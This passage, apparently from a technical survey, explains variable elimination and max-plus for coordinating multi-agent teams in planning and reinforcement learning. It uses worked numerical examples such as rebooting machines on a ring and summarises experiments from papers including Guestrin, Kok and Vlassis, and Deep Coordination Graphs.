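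With equal weight on every state, the solution for the four agents is $w_0 \approx 29.54$ and $w_i \approx 1.38$ for each machine. An agent that acts greedily on this value function reboots its machine if it has failed or if the previous machine has failed, and otherwise waits. Starting with all four machines working, this policy earns 34.00 on average. The value function gives 35.05 for that state, which is an upper bound on the optimal value, so the policy is at most 1.05 below optimal.

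### States and actions in one graph

The offline maximum ranges over states as well as actions, so its graph has a node for every state variable and every agent. Online, the team knows the state, so the graph has nodes only for the agents. The offline width can therefore be much larger than the online width.

In the example, each lookahead term involves only one agent's action, so the online graph has no edges and each agent can choose alone. In the offline graph, the states form a ring and each action is connected to two of them, so the width is 2. If the designer adds a basis function for each pair of neighbouring machines, the online graph becomes a ring of agents, with width 2. Each new offline term covers the states of three machines and the actions of two agents, so the offline width is at least 4.

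A team may thus be able to coordinate easily in every state but unable to compute the value function it needs. The structures that shrink tables in ordinary elimination also help here. For example, counting how many neighbours are infected made the linear program for the vaccination problem much faster.

*Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, 2013) also splits up the computation, arranging a large system as a hierarchy of small subsystems. Each agent solves a linear program for its own part and exchanges messages with the others until their plans agree. If two parts of the hierarchy have the same structure, they can share plans and messages.

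### Optimal for the approximate values

Both uses of elimination are exact, but neither makes the team's policy optimal. The offline step finds the best weights for the linear program, and the online step finds the greedy joint action under the resulting value function. If the basis functions can't approximate the true value function well, that action may be poor.

Suppose the designer of the four-machine ring uses the constant function as the only basis function. The linear program then gives $w_0 = 40$, the value of four machines that work forever. Since this value function is the same in every state, the agents consider only the immediate reward. Rebooting lowers that reward by 0.5, so they never reboot, even when all four machines have failed.

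*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* states that the quality of the greedy policy is not guaranteed in general. The weights $\alpha(s)$ also matter once the value function is approximate, because they determine which states the program prioritizes when fitting it. Equal weights are convenient, but in the ring they treat states with half the machines down as typical, which is rare in a well-run network.

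Approximate policy iteration, a second method in the same article, does bound the policy's loss. If the method converges to a policy, the loss is at most $2\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is an error the method computes as it runs. At $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is $38\beta$. But the method lists the actions one by one, so Guestrin and colleagues could not use it for teams.

In a comparison with a single administrator and up to 32 machines, the linear program was much faster than policy iteration. With the same basis functions, policy iteration found slightly better policies for some network sizes. However, the linear program took less time with basis functions over three consecutive machines than policy iteration took with basis functions over single machines, and its policies were then much better.

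### Thirty agents that reboot computers

In their main experiment, Guestrin and colleagues assigned an agent to each machine in a computer network. A machine's status is good, faulty or dead, and its load is idle, loaded or successful, so a network of $n$ machines has $9^n$ states. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to become faulty and die. The agents receive a shared reward of 1 whenever a process finishes, and processes take longer on faulty machines. At each step, every agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Rebooting makes the machine good again but loses any running process. With 30 agents, there are over $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions.

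The networks included a star, with one server and many clients, and a "ring of rings". Guestrin and colleagues tried two sets of basis functions. The "single" set has functions of one machine's status or load, and the "pair" set adds functions of the statuses of two neighbouring machines. They could not use the pair set on the ring of rings because the width was too large. In every other case, the running time grew linearly with the number of agents, as expected when the width stays fixed.

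They compared the policies with two learning methods by Schneider and colleagues. In distributed reward, neighbouring agents share their rewards, and in distributed value functions, they share their estimates of future value. Under both methods, the agents learned for 10,000 iterations, and each observed only its own machine.

On the star and on the ring of rings, the linear program with single functions achieved significantly higher rewards than either learning method. Guestrin and colleagues call this a fair comparison because none of the three needs communication while the team acts. But the linear program had a full model of the network, while the other two had to learn from experience, so some of the advantage may come from the model. Pair functions improved the result further where the width was small enough to use them, but they require agents to communicate while acting.

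The policies' values came close to an upper bound on the optimal value, computed by removing the harm that machines do to their neighbours. They came close even though the bound is loose, since a dead neighbour raises a machine's chance of dying by about half. The policies also made sense. In the star with pair functions, the team rebooted a faulty server even if this lost a process, because a dead server would endanger every client. It let a faulty client run until its process finished or the machine died.

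### Tree search with local averages

The linear program needs a factored model and good basis functions. If the team has only a simulator, it can instead plan online by looking ahead from its current situation. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many futures and storing them as a tree. Each node represents a situation and records how often the search has tried each action there and the average total reward that followed. The search favours actions with high averages, but adds a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

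For a team, each node needs a record for every joint action. In the firefighting problem with ten agents, that means 59,049 records, so even 10,000 simulations can't try each joint action once. Amato and Oliehoek therefore keep separate records for each scope $e$, a variant they call factored statistics. If $h$ is the history of joint actions and observations so far, the search chooses the joint action that maximises

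$$\sum_e \left[ Q_e(h,a_e) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_h+1)}{n_{a_e}}} \right].$$

Here $Q_e(h,a_e)$ is the average total reward when the agents in $e$ took actions $a_e$, $N_h$ is the number of simulations that reached this node, and $n_{a_e}$ is the number in which those agents took $a_e$. The constant $c$ controls exploration. After 100 visits, a combination tried 4 times gets a bonus of about $1.07c$, and one tried 50 times gets $0.30c$. With nine pairs of firefighters and nine combinations per pair, each simulation updates one entry in each of the nine tables, so every entry soon has data.

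The expression is a sum of local terms, so elimination can maximise it. But the search must do this at every simulated step inside the tree. With 10,000 simulations of up to ten steps, one real decision may require 100,000 maximisations. For the ten firefighters, who form a chain, each maximisation takes only 84 sums.

In larger or denser teams, repeating the maximisation severely limits the width. Suppose 100 agents must decide within a second on a computer that does a billion sums per second. Each maximisation can then take at most 10,000 sums, which limits the width to 5 with two actions per agent and to 1 with five or ten. If the team had to maximise only once, the limits would be 22 with two actions, 9 with five and 6 with ten.

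Joint observations cause a similar problem because the tree also branches on them. With ten firefighters who each see flames or no flames, there are 1,024 possible joint observations per step. In a second variant, factored trees, Amato and Oliehoek build a separate tree for each scope, recording only the actions and observations of the agents in that scope. These trees reuse nodes more often and find good policies with very few simulations. But a local history leaves out information that affects future rewards, and Amato and Oliehoek show that this variant may never settle on stable values.

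In the sensor problem, where the team tracks a moving target, factored trees levelled off at a poor policy because the local histories no longer contained the target's previous position. Factored trees also levelled off in the four-agent firefighting problem, while factored statistics ended with performance close to that of the ordinary search.

*Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2023) proves that planning with a simulator takes a polynomial amount of computation and a polynomial number of simulator calls if the planner has a procedure that returns the greedy joint action for any value function it considers. Elimination can serve as this procedure when the width is small. The bounds are better if the value function is a sum of separate parts.

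### Elimination or max-plus inside the search

Tree search can normally stop at any time and return the best action found so far. Elimination weakens this property because it produces no joint action until it finishes. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces elimination with max-plus, which can stop after any round of messages.

If the agents add the exploration bonus to every message, it travels around each cycle in the graph and grows with every round, so Choudhury and colleagues add bonuses only after the last round. In tests with four machines, a bonus for each agent's own action was enough, provided that the search also kept a separate average for each agent. The agents leave out all bonuses when they choose the action to carry out.

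The first test of the method used the rebooting problem. With 32 agents in a ring and 16,000 simulations per decision, max-plus took about 16 seconds and elimination took about 35. The policies from max-plus and elimination performed about equally well, except on the ring of rings, where max-plus did better. Ordinary tree search ran out of memory with more than eight agents on a computer with 128 GB.

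The difference in speed on the ring probably comes from how the two programs manage their tables, and width probably has little to do with it. For a ring of 32 agents with two actions each, elimination needs only 246 sums, and one round of max-plus needs 256 comparisons.

The second problem is harder for elimination. Delivery drones fly across a grid to one of four vehicles and board it. They are penalized for coming too close to each other or boarding at the same moment. Each drone has ten actions. Drones share an edge if they are close together or have the same destination, so the graph changes as they move. With eight drones, max-plus took about 1 second per decision and elimination took about 40 seconds. Elimination soon ran out of memory as the team grew, while max-plus could handle 48 drones.

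With 48 drones, elimination would have failed even with a faster program or a better elimination order. At least 12 of the drones must share a destination, and those drones are all connected to one another. Eliminating the first of them requires a table over at least 11 others, which has at least $10^{11}$ entries and takes up at least 800 GB at 8 bytes per entry.

Choudhury and colleagues also argue that elimination can't use a changing graph, because the planner would have to keep records for every group of agents that could become connected. That is true if each fully connected group has its own table. If the planner keeps records only for pairs of agents, as it does for max-plus, elimination can build its larger tables from the pairwise records each time. It still needs a new elimination order whenever the graph changes, and the width is still a problem.

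### When the team cannot see the whole state

Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) compare elimination and max-plus in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, for teams that see only part of the state but share their observations. Such a team must also estimate the state, which it can do with a set of sample states, each weighted by how well it fits the agents' observations. With many agents, hardly any sample fits all the observations, so some of their planners keep a separate set for each edge of the coordination graph and weight its samples using only the observations of the two agents on that edge.

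They tested three problems:

| Problem | Actions per agent | Time limit per decision | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting fires along a row of houses | 2 | 5 s | max-plus |
| Sampling rocks on a grid | up to 20 | 15 s | elimination |
| Capturing a moving target | 4 | 5 s | elimination |

The largest firefighting team had 64 firefighters and the largest rock-sampling team had 6 robots, compared with 10 and 2 in earlier work. Six robots with 20 actions each have 64 million joint actions. Planners that treated the team as a single agent could not run with more than 20 firefighters or 5 robots.

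The results in the last column do not show how much exactness matters. The firefighters form a chain, and in the other two problems Galesloot and colleagues chose either a chain or a set of separate pairs. Max-plus is exact on all of these graphs if it runs until its messages stop changing, so it should find the same maximum as variable elimination. The differences must come from something else, such as speed, early stopping or how each method breaks ties.

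The robots move around, so any two of them may need to coordinate, and a fixed chain or set of pairs leaves out most of these interactions. Even so, using such a graph improved planning with many agents. With few agents, planning over whole joint actions was often better. The choice of graph also affected performance on rock sampling, which went up and down between odd team sizes, which used chains, and even team sizes, which used pairs.

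### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners use other methods to avoid listing joint actions. *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses lifting, which handles interchangeable objects as groups. Lifting is related to elimination with counts.

*NonZero* (2026) challenges the assumption behind factored statistics, arguing that sums of separate values are too restrictive for complex tasks. It also argues that sampling joint actions at random often misses the few good ones. Its tree search uses information about how agents interact to decide which joint actions to explore. The parity and telegram games show that the restriction to sums can be a serious problem, although a sum with the wrong values may still have its maximum at the best joint action.

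*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) considers two teams that play against each other. Like Guestrin and colleagues' method, its planner works in two stages. It solves small games between parts of the two teams offline, then uses the solutions to guide an online tree search over the full game. Variable elimination does not apply directly to such games, because one team tries to maximise the value while the other tries to minimise it.

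## Using elimination when learning from experience

A team without a model or simulator must estimate its payoff functions from the rewards it receives while acting. In Q-learning, it must maximize over joint actions both to choose what to do and to compute the target for each update, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. When choosing, most learners play the best joint action under their current estimates and pick a random one only with a small probability.

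### One update on the ring

In sparse cooperative Q-learning, the method of Kok and Vlassis, each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i$ and the team tries to maximise the sum. The edge-based version splits an agent's reward equally among its edges. After each step, it updates the table for every pair of neighbours:

$$Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j) \leftarrow Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha\left[\frac{R_i}{|N(i)|} + \frac{R_j}{|N(j)|} + \gamma\, Q_{ij}(s',a_i^*,a_j^*) - Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)\right].$$

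Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|N(i)|$ is the number of neighbours agent $i$ has, and $a^*$ is the best joint action in the next state, which elimination can find.

Suppose the four tables of the ring in the worked example are the team's current estimates. The team plays $(1,1,0,0)$, agents 1 to 4 receive rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the state stays the same. Elimination gives $a^* = (0,0,1,1)$, worth 13. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the updates are:

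| Edge | Old estimate | Share of rewards | Value at $a^*$ | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.32 |
| 2–4 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.40 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.26 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.96 |

The four targets add up to 15.7, which is the total reward of 4 plus $0.9 \times 13$. The local updates therefore add up to an ordinary Q-learning update of the team's total, from 11 to 11.94. Each pair needs only its own table, the rewards of its two agents, and their two actions in $a^*$.

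### What a poor maximiser does to the targets

The target for edge 3–4 uses the value 2, although the largest entry in the edge's table is 3. If every edge used its own largest entry, the values would add up to 14, which no joint action achieves, and the total target would be 0.9 too high. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues train their pairwise functions this way and use max-sum only to choose actions. Their targets take little computation, but where pairs overlap, they can combine values that require one agent to take two different actions at once.

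A maximiser that returns a real joint action makes the opposite error. If it got stuck at $(1,1,0,0)$, worth 11, the total target would be $4 + 0.9 \times 11 = 13.9$, or 1.8 too low. The error then spreads, because later targets build on the estimates that this one has lowered. If the maximiser is always up to $\delta$ short, the learned values can end up too low by as much as

$$\gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \gamma^3\delta + \dots = \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

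which is 18 for $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An error of the same size everywhere would not change which joint action looks best. The harm comes when the maximiser does worse in some states than in others, so that the team learns to avoid states where it merely failed to find a good joint action.

Exact maximisation is biased while the estimates are noisy, because the joint action with the highest estimated total is often one whose value the team has overestimated. A common remedy is double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the joint action and another to evaluate it.

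### Coordinated reinforcement learning

*Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) introduced the first learning methods to use elimination. Its version of Q-learning computes a single error for the whole team, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, and every agent uses it to adjust its own function. After the agents compute this error by passing messages, each update is local. Agents can use different kinds of function, such as a neural network for one and a table for another.

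In the ring, the team's error is $15.7 - 11 = 4.7$. If each of the four tables increases by $0.2 \times 4.7 = 0.94$, their total rises by 3.76 instead of 0.94. The effective learning rate is $\alpha$ times the number of tables. With twelve tables and $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 2.4, so an update overshoots the target by 1.4 times the original error. The error grows with each repeated update.

This probably explains a poor result in Kok and Vlassis's tests with twelve agents, where coordinated Q-learning settled at 41–44% of the optimal reward, about what random actions would earn. They attribute the failure to updating every local function with the whole team's error, which makes the values diverge. But they used $\alpha = 0.2$ for every method, and a smaller learning rate would have avoided this instability. The shared error would still not show which agents earned the reward. If one agent earns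 5 and another loses 5, the team's reward is zero and neither agent's function reflects what it did.

Guestrin and colleagues did not test their Q-learning method. Their experiments used least-squares policy iteration, which learns from a stored set of transitions:

1. Let the team act at random, and store each state, joint action, reward and next state.
2. For every stored transition, use elimination to find the best joint action in the next state under the current weights.
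3. Solve a system of linear equations for new weights that fit the stored rewards and these next joint actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

They applied it to the problem of rebooting computers, on stars of 3 to 15 machines and rings of rings of 6 to 18 machines. About 600 transitions per machine were enough to learn a good policy. For 15 machines that is 9,000 transitions, compared with about $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of a state and a joint action. The policies were about as good as those from the linear program, which uses a full model of the network.

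To give both methods similar basis functions, Guestrin and colleagues computed the learner's functions by backprojection, which uses the model. The learner had to find the weights from experience, but it started with functions that already suited the problem, so the comparison is not quite between learning with a model and learning without one.

### Random choices that stay coordinated

The third method of Guestrin and colleagues adjusts a stochastic policy directly by gradient ascent on its parameters. The policy gives each joint action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. To draw a joint action without listing them all, the agents run elimination with sums in place of maxima. They replace each payoff function with its exponential, then eliminate each agent by multiplying the functions that involve it and summing over that agent's actions. The second pass draws each agent's action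 in turn, from a distribution that depends on the actions already drawn.

In the ring, eliminating agent 4 produces a table with entries $e^4+e^5$, $e^1+e^7$, $e^6+e^0$ and $e^3+e^2$ for the four combinations of $a_2$ and $a_3$. The exponents are the sums from the original elimination. Eliminating agents 3 and 2 then leaves agent 1 with the values 455,201 for action 0 and 73,723 for action 1, so it plays 0 with probability 0.86. The best joint action, $(0,0,1,1)$, has probability $e^{13}/528{,}924$, or about 0.84. If each agent drew its action independently with the same individual probabilities, the team would often mix parts of two good joint actions.

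### How well the local updates learn

Kok and Vlassis tested their own method on 480 random graphs with twelve agents and four actions each, in a problem with a single state. On each edge, one pair of actions gave a reward between 5 and 15. If only one of the two agents chose its action from that pair, the reward was 0, and all other combinations gave between 0 and 10. The agents knew the graph but had to learn the rewards, and each saw only the total from its edges.

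These are the average rewards after 15,000 rounds, as a share of the optimum:

| Method | 1–2 neighbours per agent | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Random search, keeping the best joint action | 0.927 | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| One table per agent, elimination | 1.000 | 0.998 | – | – |
| One table per edge, elimination | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
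| One table per edge, max-plus | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.965 |

The last two rows use a variant of the edge update that first computes an error for each agent and then divides it among the agent's edges. The simpler update in the worked example did slightly worse, with 0.926 on the densest graphs, little better than random search. A tabular learner has to try many combinations before its estimates are accurate, while random search could keep a good combination it found by chance.

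The tables that cover an agent and all its neighbours gave the best results on sparse graphs, but they quickly became too large. On the densest graphs they would have held 33,792 numbers on average, compared with 440 for the edge tables. Kok and Vlassis did not test them on graphs with more than three neighbours per agent, because each run took more than a day.

Replacing elimination with max-plus lowered performance by at most 1.2 percentage points, and made no clear difference with the simpler edge update. The max-plus learner kept the best joint action found during its rounds of messages, so it rarely produced a very poor target. These problems also had no later states for errors to spread through, so they are a mild test of the maximiser.

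A second test did involve a sequence of decisions. Eight sensors in two rows had to track two moving targets. Each sensor could focus to its left, to its right or not at all, and focusing gave it a reward of −1. At least three sensors had to focus on a target at once to hit it. Three hits captured it, and the three sensors credited with the capture each received a reward of 10. The coordination graph had an induced width of 3, so elimination was easy.

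After 10,000 episodes, the edge-based learner earned 28.9 per episode with elimination and 27.7 with max-plus, a difference that Kok and Vlassis do not consider significant. A learner with a single table for all 6,561 joint actions earned 19.1, and agents that learned alone earned 6.0. The optimal policy, with the same amount of random exploration, earned 38.5. All the methods fell well short of this, and a better maximiser could not have closed the gap. Pairwise tables cannot fully represent a rule about three sensors, and larger tables need far more experience to fill.

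### Deciding what to try next

Random exploration wastes many trials on joint actions that the team already knows are bad. The team can instead favour joint actions with uncertain values, which changes the function that elimination has to maximise. The simplest setting is a one-step problem that the team faces repeatedly. The team's regret is the total payoff it loses compared with always playing the best joint action. Wind farms are one application, and *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* cites 2018 work on them by Bargiacchi and colleagues.

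Suppose that each local payoff lies between 0 and 1 and that the team observes all of them separately. Let $\hat\mu_e(a_e)$ be the average payoff so far when the agents in scope $e$ took actions $a_e$, and $n_e(a_e)$ the number of times they did. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the true value of a joint action is very unlikely to exceed

$$\sum_e \hat\mu_e(a_e) + \sqrt{\frac{L}{2}\sum_e \frac{1}{n_e(a_e)}},$$

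where $L$ is larger the more certain the team wants to be. The team plays the joint action for which this upper limit is highest.

The square root covers the whole sum because errors in different tables partly cancel. With nine equally uncertain tables, the bonus is three times that of a single table. Amato and Oliehoek's tree search adds a separate square root for each table, which would make the bonus nine times that of a single table. Their bonus works with ordinary elimination but overstates the uncertainty of the total.

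The tighter bonus does not split, because the effect of one table's uncertainty depends on how uncertain the others are. Elimination can still handle it by storing pairs of numbers: the sum of the averages so far, and the sum of the terms $1/n_e$. Suppose $L = 2$, so that the bonus is the square root of the second number, and that agent 3 has three options for some action of its only neighbour:

| Option | Average payoff | Times tried | Pair |
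|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 25 | (0.6, 0.04) |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| C | 0.4 | 10 | (0.4, 0.10) |

Option C has a lower average than B and is less uncertain, so it can never be the best choice and agent 3 discards it. The same rule keeps undominated vectors in problems with several objectives. Whether A or B is better depends on the rest of the team. If the other tables add nothing to the uncertainty, B scores $0.5 + \sqrt{0.25} = 1.0$ and A scores 0.8. If they add 2 to the second number, A's share of the score is $0.6 + \sqrt{2.04} \approx 2.03$ and B's is $0.5 + \sqrt{2.25} = 2.0$. Agent 3 therefore has to keep both pairs.

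A bound on the rest of the team's uncertainty allows more pruning. B has the larger bonus, but this advantage shrinks as the others' uncertainty grows. If the others can add at most 0.5, B still scores higher at that limit, with 1.37 to A's 1.33. B therefore also scores higher for any smaller amount, so A can be pruned. In the worst case, as with several objectives, nothing can be pruned.

The same upper limits lead to a bound on regret. As long as they hold, and the matching lower limits too, the team loses at most twice the bonus of the joint action it plays. Each time it plays a combination, the corresponding $1/n_e$ shrinks. Once every table entry has at least one observation, adding up the losses over $T$ further rounds gives a regret of at most

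$$\sqrt{2\,L\,T\,E\,(1+\ln T)},$$

where $E$ is the total number of table entries. For the row of ten firefighters, $E$ is only 81. The average loss per round therefore falls towards zero without the team ever trying most of its joint actions. $L$ has to be large enough for the limits to hold for all joint actions at once, so it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

### Neural networks in place of tables

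Tables cannot cover the huge state spaces of video games or robots with cameras. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) replaces the tables with neural networks. All pairs of agents share one network, which takes a summary of what two agents have observed and done and outputs a payoff for each combination of their actions. Because every pair trains the same network, the team does not have to see each pair try every combination.

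In a StarCraft II battle with eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so the network would need 169 outputs per pair. Each step trains only the output for the combination the pair played. Böhmer and colleagues therefore also use an approximation that writes the payoffs as a sum of $K$ products, each with one factor per agent. With $K = 1$ this takes 26 outputs, and each gets more training.

The method uses max-plus to choose actions and compute targets. If the designer does not know which agents interact, the graph can include every pair, but elimination then has no advantage over listing every joint action.

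Pairwise payoffs help with a problem called relative overgeneralisation. Suppose two hunters earn 1 if they attack a dangerous animal together, but a hunter who attacks alone loses the team 2. While both act at random, half of each hunter's attacks are solitary, so attacking earns $-0.5$ on average. A method that keeps a separate value for each hunter therefore learns that neither should attack. A pairwise table stores the payoff of 1 for a joint attack separately from the losses. Böhmer and colleagues report that their method was the only one in their comparison to solve the harder versions of these tasks. In StarCraft II, it beat QMIX, a leading method that combines one value per agent, on some levels.

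Much of the later work changes the graph. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list versions with dynamic graphs (2021), sparse graphs (2022), graphs that account for groups of agents (2024), and graphs based on influence or on meta-learning (2025). A sparse learned graph could make exact elimination possible again if its width is small.

Their own method, from 2026, adds constraints to this line of work and keeps the complete graph. For teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents, they trained one model and varied the weight on collisions after training. At each level of safety, its best settings covered at least as many landmarks as any of the five other methods they tested. Each of those methods needed a new model for every trade-off. With ten agents, one of them matched its coverage at some settings, though less reliably. All the tests used the same navigation task.

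### Policies that see earlier agents' actions

Elimination leaves each agent with a best-response function. *Action Dependency Graphs* proposes learning such functions directly. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each agent's policy takes as input the state and the actions of some of the agents before it. The team can then act without maximising over joint actions.

An example with three agents in a line, 1–2–3, shows why it matters which actions an agent sees. The team earns 2 if all three choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. If they choose separately, they can get stuck on action 1, because no single agent gains by switching. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, then agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow.

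Suppose that agents 1 and 3 choose separately and agent 2 sees both actions. The team can get stuck again if agent 2 plays 1 only when both of the others do, because neither of them gains by switching alone. To avoid this, agent 3 would have to see agent 1's action, although the two share no payoff. Elimination adds the same link, the fill edge 1–3, when it removes agent 2 first.

The theorem in *Action Dependency Graphs* gives a condition that prevents this. If the agents are numbered in the order they choose, agent $i$ must see the actions of all earlier agents that neighbour at least one of agents $i, i+1, \dots, n$ in the coordination graph. A policy is locally optimal if, for every state and every combination of actions an agent might see, that agent's action is the best on average given the other agents' policies. Under the condition, every locally optimal policy is globally optimal.

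The proof works backwards from agent $n$, as elimination does. Agent $n$ sees all its neighbours' actions, so its action is optimal whatever the earlier agents have done. If agents $i+1$ to $n$ respond optimally to any earlier actions, then agent $i$ can too, because it sees every earlier action that affects the payoffs not yet determined. Repeating this step back to agent 1 shows that the joint action is optimal.

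The actions that agent $i$ must see always include those that its best-response function would need, but there can be more. Take the tree with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5, and eliminate the agents in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1:

| Agent | Must see, under the theorem | Needs in elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Agent 4 must see agent 3's action because agent 3 is a neighbour of agent 5, which chooses later. But agent 4 shares a payoff only with agent 2, so agent 3's action cannot change agent 4's best choice. With five actions per agent, agent 4's policy has to cover 25 combinations of actions by agents 2 and 3 in each state, instead of only agent 2's 5 actions.

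A better numbering removes the excess here, because the tree is the line 4–2–1–3–5 and, if the agents choose in that order, each one needs to see only the agent before it. But for some large trees, the sets in the theorem grow with the logarithm of the number of agents under any numbering, while elimination never needs more than one neighbour. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and a designer who knows the elimination order could often use smaller sets.

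The experiments compared three kinds of policies: sparse ones that condition only on the earlier actions the theorem requires, dense ones that condition on all earlier actions, and separate ones that condition on none.

- **Matrix games.** On stars, rings, trees and meshes with several stable but suboptimal joint actions, the sparse and dense policies both reached the optimum. The separate ones often got stuck. Dense policies took longer per learning step.
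- **Traffic lights.** Nine lights on a simulated 3-by-3 grid each saw only their own intersection. Over ten random seeds, the sparse and dense policies learned faster than the separate ones but ended only slightly better. Deep coordination graphs had trouble converging.
- **StarCraft II.** On one very hard map, again with ten seeds, adding sparse dependencies to QMIX improved it and adding dense ones made it worse. A deep coordination graph with the same sparse graph did worse than one with every pair.

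The matrix games match the theorem's assumptions most closely. In the other two tests, the agents saw only part of the state and used neural networks, so the guarantee did not apply. For StarCraft, the designers also had to invent a coordination graph. *Action Dependency Graphs* suggests that the sparse deep coordination graph did badly because max-plus becomes less accurate with fewer edges. But max-plus is exact on trees, and it did better on sparser graphs in tests by Kok and Vlassis, so an invented graph that left out important pairs of agents seems a likelier cause.

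### Can separate agents carry out a joint choice?

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) objects that a good value function is not enough. Even if it identifies the best joint action, agents that each act on their own policy may be unable to carry it out. The proof uses two agents with actions 0 and 1. Each earns 1 for action 1 by itself, and the pair earns 3 if both choose 0 and loses 2 if they differ. The totals are:

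| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −1 | 2 |

If each agent looks only at its own payoff and ignores the pairwise table, both play 1 and the team gets 2 instead of 3. In elimination, agent 2 reports that it can add 3 if agent 1 plays 0 and 1 if agent 1 plays 1. Agent 1 compares $0 + 3$ with $1 + 1$ and plays 0. Agent 2 learns this in the second pass and also plays 0. If both agents know the tables and break ties by the same rule, each can do this calculation separately, without exchanging messages.

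The objection is stronger when agents have private information. In the main test of *Action-Graph Policies*, six agents each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. An agent that sees only its own number can do little better than to act when that number is above two thirds. If all six follow this rule, exactly two act with probability 0.329. The paper's method succeeded 95.7% of the time, deep coordination graphs 45%, and QMIX 23%.

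The method achieves this by letting the agents exchange information before they act. A neural network combines all their observations and gives each agent a summary. If the six agents shared their numbers, each could work out for itself whether it was in the top two. The test therefore shows the value of communication, not a flaw in maximising a factored value function. *Action-Graph Policies* notes that deep coordination graphs also pass messages when they act, so its theorem about agents that act separately does not apply to them.

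If agents see different things and cannot communicate at all while acting, they cannot use the second pass. They have to agree on a policy for each agent in advance, as in the Bayesian games of Oliehoek and colleagues.
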